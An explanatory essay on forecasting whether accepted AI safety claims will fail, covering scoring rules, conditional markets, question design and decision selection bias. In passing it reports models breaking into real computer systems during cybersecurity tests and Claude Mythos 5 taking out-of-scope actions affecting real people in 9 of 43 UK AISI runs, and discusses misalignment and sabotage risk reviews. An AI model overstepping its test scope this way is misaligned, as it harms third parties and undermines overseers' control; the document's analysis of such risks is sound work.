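# Eliciting conditional forecasts about whether AI safety claims will hold up

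## What is being asked when a safety claim is forecast

A safety claim is a statement that an AI system does not pose a named risk above a named level under stated conditions. Developers make such claims when they want to continue training a system or release it, and a reviewer, such as a committee of executives or a government agency, decides whether to accept them. Some of the claims that reviewers accept will turn out to be false. The people who are responsible for AI systems therefore mostly need a conditional forecast, which is the probability that a claim will turn out to be false given that the reviewer accepted it.

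A safety case supports the claim with a structured argument and evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the format's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Interest in using it for the most capable AI systems took off in 2024. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), one of the papers that brought the idea into the field, "safe enough" means that a system poses no unacceptable risk, rather than no risk at all. Developers have not mastered the format, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) treats safety cases as "an aspirational north star". Feakins and colleagues complain that AI safety cases tend to rest on the developer's failure to find problems at release, whereas an aerospace engineer would point to design decisions made throughout development. If they are right, forecasters should not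 expect every accepted claim to hold up.

### One claim and its four outcomes

In a hypothetical example, a developer wants to release a new model and claims that, with its safeguards switched on, the model cannot materially help a novice carry out a certain dangerous task.

The vague terms in the claim need definitions. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) examines a similar claim and defines a novice as a person with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 available. Its top-level claim is that the assistant, given its safeguards, does not cause expected large-scale harm above a threshold T. A developer can defend a claim like this by arguing that the model lacks the ability to help novices cause such harm. If tests have shown that the model has this ability, the developer has to argue that the safeguards keep novices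 from using it.

Real claims closely resemble the invented one. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model stays below a threshold of "material uplift", meaning help that would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Part of the evidence was an outside study with nearly 800 participants. The study did find meaningful uplift in the radiological part of attack planning, and Amazon responded by adding filters and monitoring. External reviewers agreed that the model was safe for public release.

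Acceptance is a named reviewer's recorded decision to rely on the claim, for instance by allowing release. The reviewer varies. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The company's 2026 guidelines for training runs give each senior reviewer a veto, according to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. In the invented example, a single government agency decides whether to accept the claim.

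Failure is an event, specified in advance, that shows the claim was false. Suppose that within a year an independent laboratory runs a trial on harmless stand-ins for the dangerous task. Half of the novices get the model and the internet, the other half get only the internet, and the claim fails if the model raises the success rate by more than an agreed margin. A trial like this is feasible. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models substantially improved novices' performance on computer-based biology tasks, often to expert level or above, though success at a computer is still some way short of success at a laboratory bench. Suppose also that if the agency rejects the claim, the laboratory runs the same trial using the unreleased model. This assumption is optimistic, since a developer whose claim was just rejected has little reason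 to hand over the model, but it gives "failure" the same meaning whether the agency accepts or rejects the claim.

Before the agency decides, one forecaster's probabilities might look like this:

| | Claim fails | Claim holds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency accepts | 3% | 57% | 60% |
| Agency rejects | 12% | 28% | 40% |
| Total | 15% | 85% | 100% |

Each of the four inner cells is a joint probability, the probability that two things both happen. Adding down the first column gives the overall chance of failure:

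P(failure) = 3% + 12% = 15%.

A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another happens. To get it, keep only the row in which the condition holds and ask what share of that row is failure:

P(failure | acceptance) = 3% / 60% = 5%

P(failure | rejection) = 12% / 40% = 30%.

Out of 100 claims like this one, the agency accepts 60, of which 3 fail, and rejects 40, of which 12 would have failed the same trial. The failure rate of accepted claims is therefore 3 out of 60, or 5%. The 3% in the corner is the share of all claims that are accepted and then fail. The easiest mistake is to read it as the failure rate of accepted claims, which understates the risk by two fifths.

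A regulator wants the 5% in order to judge its reviewers, but it needs the other figures too, because reviewers who accepted every claim could also reach 5% if they only dealt with very careful developers. Here, if reviewers accepted claims at random, 15% of those claims would fail, so the review has cut the failure rate from 15% to 5%. It has also rejected 40 claims, 28 of which would have held.

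An insurer is interested only in accepted claims, because it covers only systems that go on the market. On a policy that pays out 20 million dollars if the claim fails, the expected payout is 1 million at the 5% rate for accepted claims and 3 million at the 15% overall rate. An insurer that priced from the overall rate would lose its customers to one that used the rate for accepted claims. A developer's board is in a similar position when executives decide which claims to accept. It rarely examines the safety case itself, and the 5% is the risk that remains after the executives have accepted a claim. None of these users should treat 5% as the failure rate that would follow if the agency were forced to accept every claim, which is a separate, causal question.

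### Paying for an honest number

A forecaster who believes that a safety claim has a 5% chance of failing may not report 5% if the payment rule rewards a different answer. Suppose the agency has already accepted the claim, so that only failure is in doubt, and pays her one dollar for every percentage point she assigned to the actual outcome. If she reports 5%, she expects 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 95 = 90.50 dollars. If she reports 0%, she expects 0.95 × 100 = 95 dollars. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) makes the same point with a friend who forecasts the weather. The rule is especially bad for rare failures because it encourages her to report zero instead of the small probability that the agency is paying to learn.

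A proper scoring rule is a payment formula that lets a forecaster expect to earn the most by reporting her true belief. Two such rules are widely used. In both, p is the reported probability of failure, and y is 1 if the claim fails and 0 if it holds.

- The Brier score, or quadratic score, is (p − y)².
- The logarithmic score is −ln p if the claim fails and −ln(1 − p) if it holds.

The Brier and logarithmic scores are both penalties in this form, so lower is better. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, warn that some researchers reverse the sign and treat them as rewards. They trace the Brier score to 1950 and the logarithmic score to 1952. Today the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and its rival Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. To turn a penalty into a payment, a sponsor multiplies it by a sum of money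 and subtracts the result from a fixed fee. This doesn't change which report is best for the forecaster.

The Brier score takes two lines to check. If the forecaster believes that failure has probability q and reports p, her expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can't control the second term. The first is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so she minimizes her expected penalty by reporting what she believes. If q is 5%, her expected penalty for an honest forecast is 0.0475.

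How much a forecaster's expected penalty rises when she misreports her belief depends on the scoring rule, and the rules differ widely when failures are rare. If a forecaster believes the chance of failure is 5% but reports 1%, her expected penalty under the Brier score rises by 0.0016, about 3% of the penalty she would expect for an honest report. Under the logarithmic score, it rises from 0.199 to 0.240, about a fifth. Neyman recommends the logarithmic score where the distinction between low and extremely low probabilities matters, as it does for most safety claims.

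The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who reports a zero probability of failure for a claim that then fails, and no sponsor can collect that. Treating every probability below some floor as if it were the floor removes the infinite penalty, but *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast, shows that with a floor of 0.001 the score is no longer proper. Below the floor, lowering the report further doesn't change the score if the claim fails and slightly improves it if the claim holds. As a result, anyone whose true probability is under about 0.27% does best to report zero. A 5% forecast is far above that threshold, but a forecast about a catastrophe could easily fall below it. The Brier score is safer for such forecasts because it needs no floor.

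All of this assumes a forecaster who cares about her expected earnings and has no other stake in the outcome.

### From one forecaster to a market

A prediction market collects forecasts from many people by letting them trade contracts. If a contract pays one dollar when the claim fails and trades at 15 cents, the price amounts to a forecast that the claim has a 15% chance of failing. Traders who think that is too low buy, and the price rises. An ordinary market needs somebody to take the other side of each trade, and there may be nobody to do so on an obscure question.

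The economist Robin Hanson's remedy is the market scoring rule, which he describes in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007). A program holds a current forecast that anyone may change. Once the outcome is known, the program pays each trader the score of her new forecast minus the score of the forecast she replaced, so she earns money if she improved the forecast and loses money if she made it worse.

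Suppose the program opens at a 10% chance of failure and pays by the logarithmic rule, written as a reward and scaled by 100 dollars. Ana moves the forecast to 20%. Ben thinks that is too high and moves it back to 15%. If the claim fails, Ana receives 100 × ln(0.20/0.10), or 69.3 dollars, and Ben pays 28.8. If it holds, Ana pays 11.8 and Ben receives 6.1. If the claim fails, the sponsor pays a net 40.5 dollars, which is the score of the closing forecast minus that of the opening one, however many people trade in between. The most this sponsor can lose is 230 dollars, which happens if traders become certain that the claim will fail and it does.

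The reasoning about proper scoring rules also applies to someone who trades only once. The score of the old forecast is fixed, so she maximises the score of the new one by being honest. Chen, Kash and colleagues warn in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that a trader who returns can report something false, wait for others to follow her, and then profit by correcting their mistakes. Profit in an ordinary market is only a rough guide to forecasting skill. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasters, points out that traders can raise their profit by betting heavily on near-certain events.

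So far the market gives only the 15% probability that the claim fails, whether or not the agency accepts it. Getting the 5% probability of failure given acceptance takes a conditional bet. Hanson's 2002 talk *Conditional Markets* splits one dollar into four tickets, for war or peace with or without a movement of troops. A dollar can be split the same way for the invented claim, with tickets for "accepted and fails", "accepted and holds", "rejected and fails" and "rejected and holds". At the forecaster's probabilities, these are worth 3, 57, 12 and 28 cents. Somebody who swaps one "accepted and holds" ticket for nineteen "accepted and fails" tickets makes a fair exchange, because each side is worth 57 cents. She has bet on failure given acceptance at odds of 19 to 1, which corresponds to a probability of 5%. If the agency rejects the claim, none of the tickets in the swap pays anything.

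A conditional market is a simpler way to make that bet. Its trades stand if the condition occurs; otherwise the market cancels them and refunds the money. A trader who thinks 5% is too low pays 5 dollars for contracts that return 100 if the claim fails. She gains 95 dollars if the agency accepts and the claim fails, loses her 5 if it accepts and the claim holds, and gets her 5 back if it rejects. A second market, conditional on rejection, would trade at 30 cents on the dollar. The logarithmic rule has the advantage that a bet on failure given acceptance does not change the market's probability of acceptance, which is 60% in the example. Hanson proves this, and also proves that no other rule has this property when there are three or more possible outcomes.

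### Where it gets difficult

The refund solves one problem but creates another. In the example, the agency rejects the claim four times in ten. When it does, traders in the acceptance market earn nothing for their work, and nobody learns whether 5% was a good forecast.

Even among accepted claims, it takes many outcomes to tell which forecasters are accurate. If 20 claims each have an independent 5% chance of failing, there is a 36% chance that none fails. In that case, a forecaster who said 1% every time scores better than one who correctly said 5%. Some failures will also stay hidden. The laboratory's trial uses stand-in tasks and a limited number of novices, so it can miss a weakness that a determined user finds two years later. A market that settles on "no failure found" then pays people for forecasting the trial's result, while the regulator or the insurer wanted to know whether the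 claim would hold up in use.

The agency can also see the market price. If a high forecast of failure leads it to reject, traders are influencing the event that determines their own payment, and Chen and colleagues show that this can make lying profitable.

Markets on these conditional questions will also have few traders. Hanson notes that the number of possible conditional questions grows roughly with the square of the number of events, while perhaps only a handful of people know much about one model's safeguards, and many of them work for the developer. A market scoring rule can work with a single informed trader because it then acts as an ordinary scoring rule, which Hanson counts as an advantage in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, but someone still has to fund the market.

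## Writing a question that can be settled

Nobody can score a forecast until its question has an answer, and safety claims are rarely stated in a way that allows one. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) complains that AI companies do not make structured, standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. She adds that there is no settled method for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Anyone who wants a forecast therefore has to rewrite the developer's claim as a question, and most of the work is deciding in advance what would count as an answer.

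### The parts of the question

Abaluck (2026) offers a useful template in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*. He asks for forecasts as precise as a contract on the commercial prediction markets Polymarket or Kalshi, and lists five components that every forecast must specify. His example is the probability of a biological disaster if OpenAI deploys a future model, GPT-7.

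| Component | Abaluck's example |
|---|---|
| Conditioning event | OpenAI opens GPT-7 to outside software developers generally before June 1, 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards |
| Outcome and severity | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least 1 million people |
| Deadline | June 1, 2029 |
| Place and population | Human deaths anywhere in the world |
| Causal role of the model | The incident would not have happened without access to GPT-7, or that access contributed substantially |

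The severity threshold is fairly easy to apply (900,000 deaths would not count), but the causal role is harder to establish. By 2029 an attacker may well have used several AI models along with textbooks and hired help. Investigators would have to judge whether the attack would have failed without GPT-7 and, if not, whether GPT-7 still contributed substantially. Since either finding is enough, most disputes would be about the meaning of "substantially".

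Two smaller gaps could also cause problems. Abaluck gives examples of the missing safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous biology requests and screening customers, but doesn't say whether the condition holds if OpenAI adopts only one of them. And because the deadline is fixed, the model would have one year to do harm if OpenAI deploys it at the end of May 2028, but two years if OpenAI deploys it a year earlier. Setting the deadline a fixed time after deployment would remove that difference.

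Abaluck would use the forecasts to decide when AI development has to stop. A government agency or its contractor would build a set of AI forecasters and give them read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each forecaster would estimate the probability of specific disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months, assuming that current and planned work continues. If the probability crossed a threshold, the regulator would pause further development of the most advanced models and could send in human auditors. Development would resume once the forecast probability of disaster if work resumed had fallen for a fixed period. Many proposals wait for a model to show a dangerous ability, but Abaluck wants the regulator to be able to act earlier. He accepts that the best human forecasters still beat the AI ones, and would use both until the AI ones catch up.

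He says that a risk of extinction above 10% within the next year would require immediate action, but otherwise leaves the threshold for others to work out. He suggests taking the largest risk as one way to combine several into a headline number. That is too lenient when moderate risks add up. Five independent risks of 4% give an 18% chance of at least one disaster, but the headline number would be only 4%.

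Abaluck also concedes that a regulator would get more use from counterfactual forecasts, which estimate how a particular rule would change the risk. He settles for conditional forecasts because counterfactual ones depend heavily on the details of the rule. A regulator can infer from a high conditional probability that some action is needed, but not which action.

His example starts from a deployment. A question about a safety claim also has to specify the claim's exact wording, what counts as accepting it, and who settles disputes.

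The exact text of the claim matters because developers revise it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, dated February 11 and March 3. It expected the public version to match the later one closely in content, though not necessarily in wording. A forecaster who read the February version might be forecasting a slightly different claim from the one that traders see in April. The list of models matters too. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reports that Anthropic argued the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible", and extended that assessment to future models within a specified scope. The question has to specify whether harm caused by one of those later models would mean that the 2025 claim has failed.

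A question should define acceptance of a claim as a dated act, such as signing a release form, because that leaves much less to argue about than an opinion does. In METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, the reviewers did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. A reviewer can think that and still believe the conclusion. Reviewers can also accept one claim and doubt a related one. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, they agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

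### A real claim as a question

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that catastrophic risk from misalignment in the company's models was low as of July 15. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developer did not intend. The argument rests on eight numbered claims, and Anthropic describes how likely each is in words. For example, it calls severe and pervasive unknown misalignment "very unlikely", and considers it "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm if such misalignment existed.

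Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf that October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

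Suppose a sponsor had put Anthropic's claim to forecasters in September 2026, before the review appeared. The question might have looked like this:

| Component | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Claim | The overall assessment in the misalignment section of the August 2026 Risk Report, public version, for all the models that the section covers |
| Acceptance | By October 31, 2026, METR publishes a review in which it agrees that the risk was low |
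| Failure | A panel finds that, as of July 15, 2026, the covered models had more than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year |
| Severity | A catastrophe means at least 1 million deaths |
| Causal role | A model acted against its developer's intentions; misuse of an obedient model does not count |
| Deadline | The panel reports by July 15, 2027 |
| Disputes | Three evaluators from outside METR and Anthropic decide by majority; if there is no majority, the sponsor refunds everyone |

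The sponsor made up the 1% figure, but had to choose some number because one reader may take "low" to mean one in a thousand and another may take it to mean one in twenty.

Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens would not settle the claim, though it would be simpler. If the true risk was 3%, Anthropic's claim was false by the 1% standard, but there was still a 97% chance that the year would pass without a catastrophe. The panel's finding gives the question an answer within a year, but it means that forecasters are predicting what three people will conclude.

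METR is also an odd choice for the reviewer whose acceptance serves as the condition. It did not decide whether Anthropic could use the models, and it worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also veto publication. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions when it reviewed their text. But a forecaster in September could not have known that, and would have had to allow for the chance that METR would disagree and the disagreement would never be published. A decision that the developer cannot suppress makes a better condition.

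METR's reason for agreeing creates a harder problem. If researchers discovered in the spring of 2027 that one of the covered models had hostile aims all along but was too weak to do much about them, the panel would have to rule that the claim held, because the risk of catastrophe really was low. Yet Anthropic's supporting claim that severe, pervasive misalignment was very unlikely would look badly wrong. That might not matter to an insurer covering only those models, but it would matter a great deal to a regulator about to review a stronger model trained in much the same way, since that model may be capable of acting on such aims. The regulator needs a separate question about the supporting claim, and splitting a safety case into parts this way requires further calculations.

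METR's doubt about methods applies to the panel too. A reassuring result is weak evidence if the test would probably give one even when the risk was high. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 15% chance that the risk was above the threshold, and that the panel would report "low" in 98% of cases where the risk was low and 90% of cases where it was high. If the panel reports "low", her estimate should fall only to 14%. The panel would report "high" about 3% of the time, and more than half of those reports would be false alarms. If she is paid according to the panel's verdict, her best forecast is 3%, even though she believes the chance of high risk is 15%.

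Better access would help the panel, which would need to test systems that the public cannot, such as Model 2, an unreleased model from the August report named in the headline of SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). When Anthropic gave a METR team employee-like access in October 2026, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out what the company looks for in an evaluator, including expertise in assessing advanced models and independence, which rules out holding equity in the company. These are sensible requirements for the panel too. METR should not sit on this panel, since it would be judging its own acceptance.

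Outsiders may be unable to check an answer even when the evaluators had good access. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw extensive private data and could publish their main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to read it. Traders who lost money on a ruling based on such evidence would have to take the ruling on trust. If the panel cannot decide either, the refund rule applies.

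### Failures that nobody finds

A claim being false is different from someone discovering that it is false, because the claim may be false from the day the developer makes it, while the evidence turns up years later or never.

According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and disclosed three incidents on July 30, 2026. In August, a fourth incident, from January, turned up in a set of transcripts the search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A question about the number of incidents before July would have been settled as three on July 31, when the right answer was at least four.

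The effect on a failure rate is simple to calculate if there are no false alarms:

P(discovered failure | acceptance) = P(failure | acceptance) × P(discovery | failure and acceptance).

In the invented example from the start, 5% of accepted claims fail. If 40% of those failures become public, the public record shows a failure rate of 5% × 40% = 2%. An honest forecaster whose payment depends on the public record will say 2%, and a regulator who takes this for the rate of false claims will think her reviewers make less than half as many mistakes as they do. She could recover the true rate by dividing 2% by 40%, but she usually won't know what share of failures become public. If she knows only that it is between 20% and 80%, the true rate could be anything from 2.5% to 10%.

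Comparisons between accepted and rejected claims are even less reliable, because released models have many users who may find a failure, whereas a rejected model may sit unused. In the example, 30% of rejected claims would have failed. If only 5% of those failures were discovered, the recorded failure rates would be 1.5% for rejected claims and 2% for accepted ones, and the agency would appear to be rejecting the safer systems. A developer can also improve its record by looking less hard for problems.

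Auditing a random sample corrects this. Suppose 50 of 1,000 accepted claims are false, and 20 of those have visibly failed. If the agency picks 200 of the 1,000 at random and investigates each one thoroughly, it will find 10 false claims on average, which gives the correct rate of 5%. About 4 of those 10 will already have visibly failed, so the agency also learns that ordinary discovery catches around 40% of false claims. It can then correct the figures for claims it has not audited, as long as the discovery rate stays the same.

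The lottery is essential because if the auditors picked the 200 most suspicious claims and found 25 failures, the agency could learn little about the other 800 from that 12.5% failure rate. The developer should not know which claims will be drawn until it has handed over its records, or it will take more care with those claims.

An audit will understate the failure rate if investigators miss some false claims. If they find only four out of five, a true rate of 5% will appear as 4%. Sampling also adds uncertainty. With 10 failures in a sample of 200, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 9%. Reviewers of advanced AI systems are unlikely to have even 1,000 comparable claims to sample from. If they had accepted 20 claims and one was false, an audit of five would miss it about three times out of four. Audited claims still give forecasters much better outcomes to settle on, but the sponsor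 has to work out how to pay for forecasts on claims whose outcome nobody will see.

### Nearer events as stand-ins

When real failures are rare or slow to appear, a sponsor can also ask about events that happen sooner and more often. For disasters, Abaluck proposes that AI forecasters also predict model release dates, the scores of unreleased models on future tests, security incidents short of a disaster, and success at persuading people to take costly actions. These questions settle often enough to show whether the forecasters' probabilities are accurate and whether their inside information helps. But skill at predicting release dates may not carry over to catastrophes, so the security incidents are probably the better test.

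Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs (21%) of the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5 took actions that went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organizations. When an event is this frequent, a few dozen runs are enough to distinguish a forecast of 20% from one of 2%. But the tests ran with the model's cyber safeguards switched off and with internet access, which the institute no longer provides as standard. The 21% therefore doesn't estimate how often customers would see such actions, and it may not match the rate in the next round of tests.

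A stand-in can also help to revise the main forecast. For that purpose it should be reasonably likely to happen, and its answer should make a real difference to the probability of failure. The logarithmic score combines the two. In the invented example, an honest 5% forecast of failure has an expected penalty of 0.199. Now consider the question whether outside testers will get around the model's safeguards within three months. The forecaster thinks this has a 20% chance of happening. If it does, she would raise her forecast to 17%, and if it doesn't, she would lower it to 2%. These figures fit together, since 0.2 × 17% + 0.8 × 2% = 5%. Once she knows the answer, her expected penalty is

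0.2 × 0.456 + 0.8 × 0.098 = 0.170.

On average, the answer to this question would therefore remove about 15% of her uncertainty. She could instead ask whether the developer will release a successor model, which she considers a coin flip. The answer would move her only to 6% or 4%, removing about 0.5% of her uncertainty. Dramatic events can also be poor choices. A question about an event that would prove the claim false, but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, would remove 1.5% on average.

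McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, used this measure to look for informative questions about AI risk. A conditional tree is a diagram that starts from today's probability of an outcome, branches at each earlier event, and gives a new probability of the outcome on every branch. They worked at the Forecasting Research Institute between May 2022 and October 2023. Their main question was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which they defined as the world's population falling below 5,000.

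The team interviewed 24 people for about an hour each. Twenty-one were experts on AI or existential risk, and three were superforecasters, meaning generalists with an excellent forecasting record. Each gave a probability of extinction and then named events that were at least 10% likely and would substantially change that estimate. The interviewers offered $1,000 for ideas that led to the best questions.

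The interviewers and several colleagues turned the ideas into 75 questions that could be settled. They drafted several versions of each and looked for cases where the answer would be "yes" even though the event the expert had in mind had not happened, or "no" even though it had. They also adjusted thresholds that made one answer almost certain. Anyone writing a question about a safety claim could use the same procedure.

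Eight superforecasters then rated the questions. They spent about a minute on each in the first round, and were told to spend about 20 minutes on each question that got through. The final round compared 13 questions from the interviews with 10 popular ones from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the popular ones. Among questions due to settle by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). For later dates the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant.

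The best question was about AI systems unintentionally killing more than a million people and the world failing to respond effectively. Even its answer would remove only 6.3% of the superforecasters' uncertainty on average, compared with 0.28% for the best of the popular questions. The second-best question overall, at 3.6%, was about AI systems keeping many people from their money, from voting or from moving freely. It ranked that high largely because of one person, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That person's answer scored 25%, while the other raters would hardly have changed their minds on average.

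It therefore matters a good deal who chooses the stand-ins. McCaslin and colleagues also surveyed 11 experts who were worried about AI, though only four to six answered each question. These experts put the risk of extinction at 17% on average, against 0.25% for the superforecasters. The most useful question for the experts was whether anyone would have built an aligned, human-level AI by 2070, but the superforecasters found it much less useful. The quick first round, in which colleagues answered in place of the experts, predicted the experts' ratings badly. For example, a question drawn at random from the bottom half of that round ranked second among the experts' questions for 2030. A sponsor who wants to know what would change a regulator's mind should therefore probably ask the regulator instead of relying on other people's guesses.

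All of these scores depend on people's predictions of how they would change their minds, and those predictions may be wrong. Two of the superforecasters roughly quadrupled their probability of extinction between the main survey and a follow-up several months later, perhaps because of the news or because the exercise had made them think. The team suggests that further research could check whether people revise their forecasts as they said they would when its questions start to settle in 2030, but nobody will know before 2100 whether the revisions were right. If an independent trial tests a safety claim within a year, a sponsor could check both much sooner.

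## What acceptance itself reveals

When an agency accepts a safety claim, outsiders learn something, because the agency usually knows more about the system than they do. In the invented example, an outside forecaster gives the claim a 15% chance of failing. If she then heard that the agency had accepted it, she would lower her estimate to 5%, even though the acceptance didn't change the model.

The 5% measures how reliable accepted claims are. Predicting what would happen if the agency accepted this particular claim requires the causal probability, which is the chance of failure if acceptance were imposed regardless of what the reviewers knew, written P(failure | do(acceptance)). If a new law forced the agency to accept every claim, and acceptance had no effect on whether a claim holds, the failure rate would be the 15% for all claims. The 10-point gap between that and the 5% is the selection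 effect.

### When acceptance causes failures

Acceptance can also change the facts. The novices in the laboratory's trial may use the internet, and once a model is public, people who find ways around its safeguards will post them there. Suppose release raises the failure rates like this:

| | Failure rate if accepted | Failure rate if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The 60 claims the agency would accept | 5% | 2% |
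| The 40 claims the agency would reject | 45% | 30% |
| All 100 claims | 21% | 13.2% |

Acceptance makes failure more likely in both groups, and adds 7.8 points overall. The agency couldn't see this in its records, which would contain only the 5% and 30% failure rates, since each claim is either accepted or rejected. Anyone comparing those two rates would wrongly conclude that acceptance made failure six times less likely.

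An insurer still needs the 5%, whatever causes the failures. A legislature considering abolishing the review needs the 15%, or the 21% if release causes failures. An agency that wants to relax its standard slightly needs the failure rate among claims that would pass only under the looser standard. Neither the conditional forecast nor the causal probability for all claims provides that rate.

The reviewer needs yet another number, the risk of failure given what she has seen. Suppose the agency sees a confidential test report on each model. Out of 100 claims, 60 have clean reports, and 3% of those claims fail. The other 40 have alarming reports, and 33% of those fail. The agency accepts 56 of the claims with clean reports and 4 of those with alarming ones, perhaps because the developer had a good explanation. That produces 56 × 3% + 4 × 33% = 3 failures among 60 accepted claims, or 5% again.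 A reviewer with an alarming report faces a 33% risk, and a market price of 5% should not reassure her, because the traders haven't seen the report and most accepted claims have clean ones.

Acceptance can also be evidence against a claim. *Prediction market does not imply causation* (Dynomight, 2022) discusses bets on whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat that year. The prices implied an 18% chance if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine and 5.4% if it didn't. Some of that difference might come from the danger of the no-fly zone, and some from what the declaration would reveal about how aggressive NATO's leaders were. Similarly, if a government rushes its reviewers when developers are also being less careful, acceptance could be a sign that a claim is weaker than usual.

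### The dispute over futarchy

Robin Hanson called the problem "decision selection bias". In the 2002 talk that described the four tickets, he warned that if traders expect the deciders to use information that traders lack, the advice in the prices may contradict what the traders believe. *Decision Selection Bias* develops his standard example, in which a company is considering whether to fire its chief executive. Traders have only a rough idea of what the shares would be worth in either case, but the board knows exactly.

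In a hypothetical example, traders consider two situations equally likely. In one, the shares are worth 150 dollars if the chief executive stays and 120 if the company fires him. In the other, they are worth 50 if he stays and 100 if he is fired. On average, the shares are worth 110 dollars if he is fired and 100 if he stays. But the board will keep him in the first situation and fire him in the second, so the conditional markets trade at 150 for keeping him and 100 for firing him. Anyone who took those prices as advice would keep him, despite the lower average.

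Hanson thinks such reversals are rare, and says he designed his example as a worst case. Safety claims raise a more ordinary worry. With the original four cells, the markets would put the chance of failure at 5% given acceptance and 30% given rejection, even though the decision doesn't affect it.

Dynomight's 2022 post gives an example closer to a safety review. The owner of a website lets banned commenters appeal, and traders bet on whether he would reinstate each commenter if he read the appeal. An assistant with good judgment forwards only the appeals that have at least an 80% chance of succeeding. Traders who know this will bid at least 80% on every appeal, including hopeless ones, because they get their money back if the owner never reads it. One reader objected that better-informed traders could take advantage of anyone who bid 80% blindly. Even so, an agency that accepts only claims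 it considers at most 5% likely to fail should worry about the same problem. Forecasts of failure conditional on acceptance would tend to sit below 5% for careful and reckless developers alike, and would do little to help the agency decide which claims to accept.

Hanson proposed futarchy, a system of government in which voters would choose the goals and betting markets would choose the policies. Dynomight argued in 2025 that letting prices make the decision does not remove the trouble that a better-informed decider causes, and called this a fundamental flaw. Suppose traders can bet on two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands on the same side, which has a 59% chance of being heads. When the market closes, the organizer flips the coin with the higher price and refunds the bets on the other. A trader may want to pay more for coin B, although it is less likely to land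 heads, because if other people discover that it always lands tails, its price will collapse and she will get her money back.

Bolton Bailey tried this on the betting site Manifold and revealed the truth about coin B a day before trading closed. Coin B rose to about 90%, according to the site's newsletter, *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* (2025). The newsletter calls the experiment an avoidable edge case, partly because somebody has to reveal the truth about one option before the market settles. Such disclosures may be unusual in politics, but in a safety review, test results keep coming in until the agency decides. The newsletter also reports that Manifold's traders beat one user 4–3 at rock-paper-scissors by playing whichever move had the highest price, but random play would win a contest like that half the time.

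In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that the coin prices were biased. He answers that the bias arises only when traders set a price, information then comes out, and the decision follows. Organizers can avoid that sequence. Dynomight had also proposed a harder version, in which the information and the decision could each come on any day, so the price stays biased right up to the decision.

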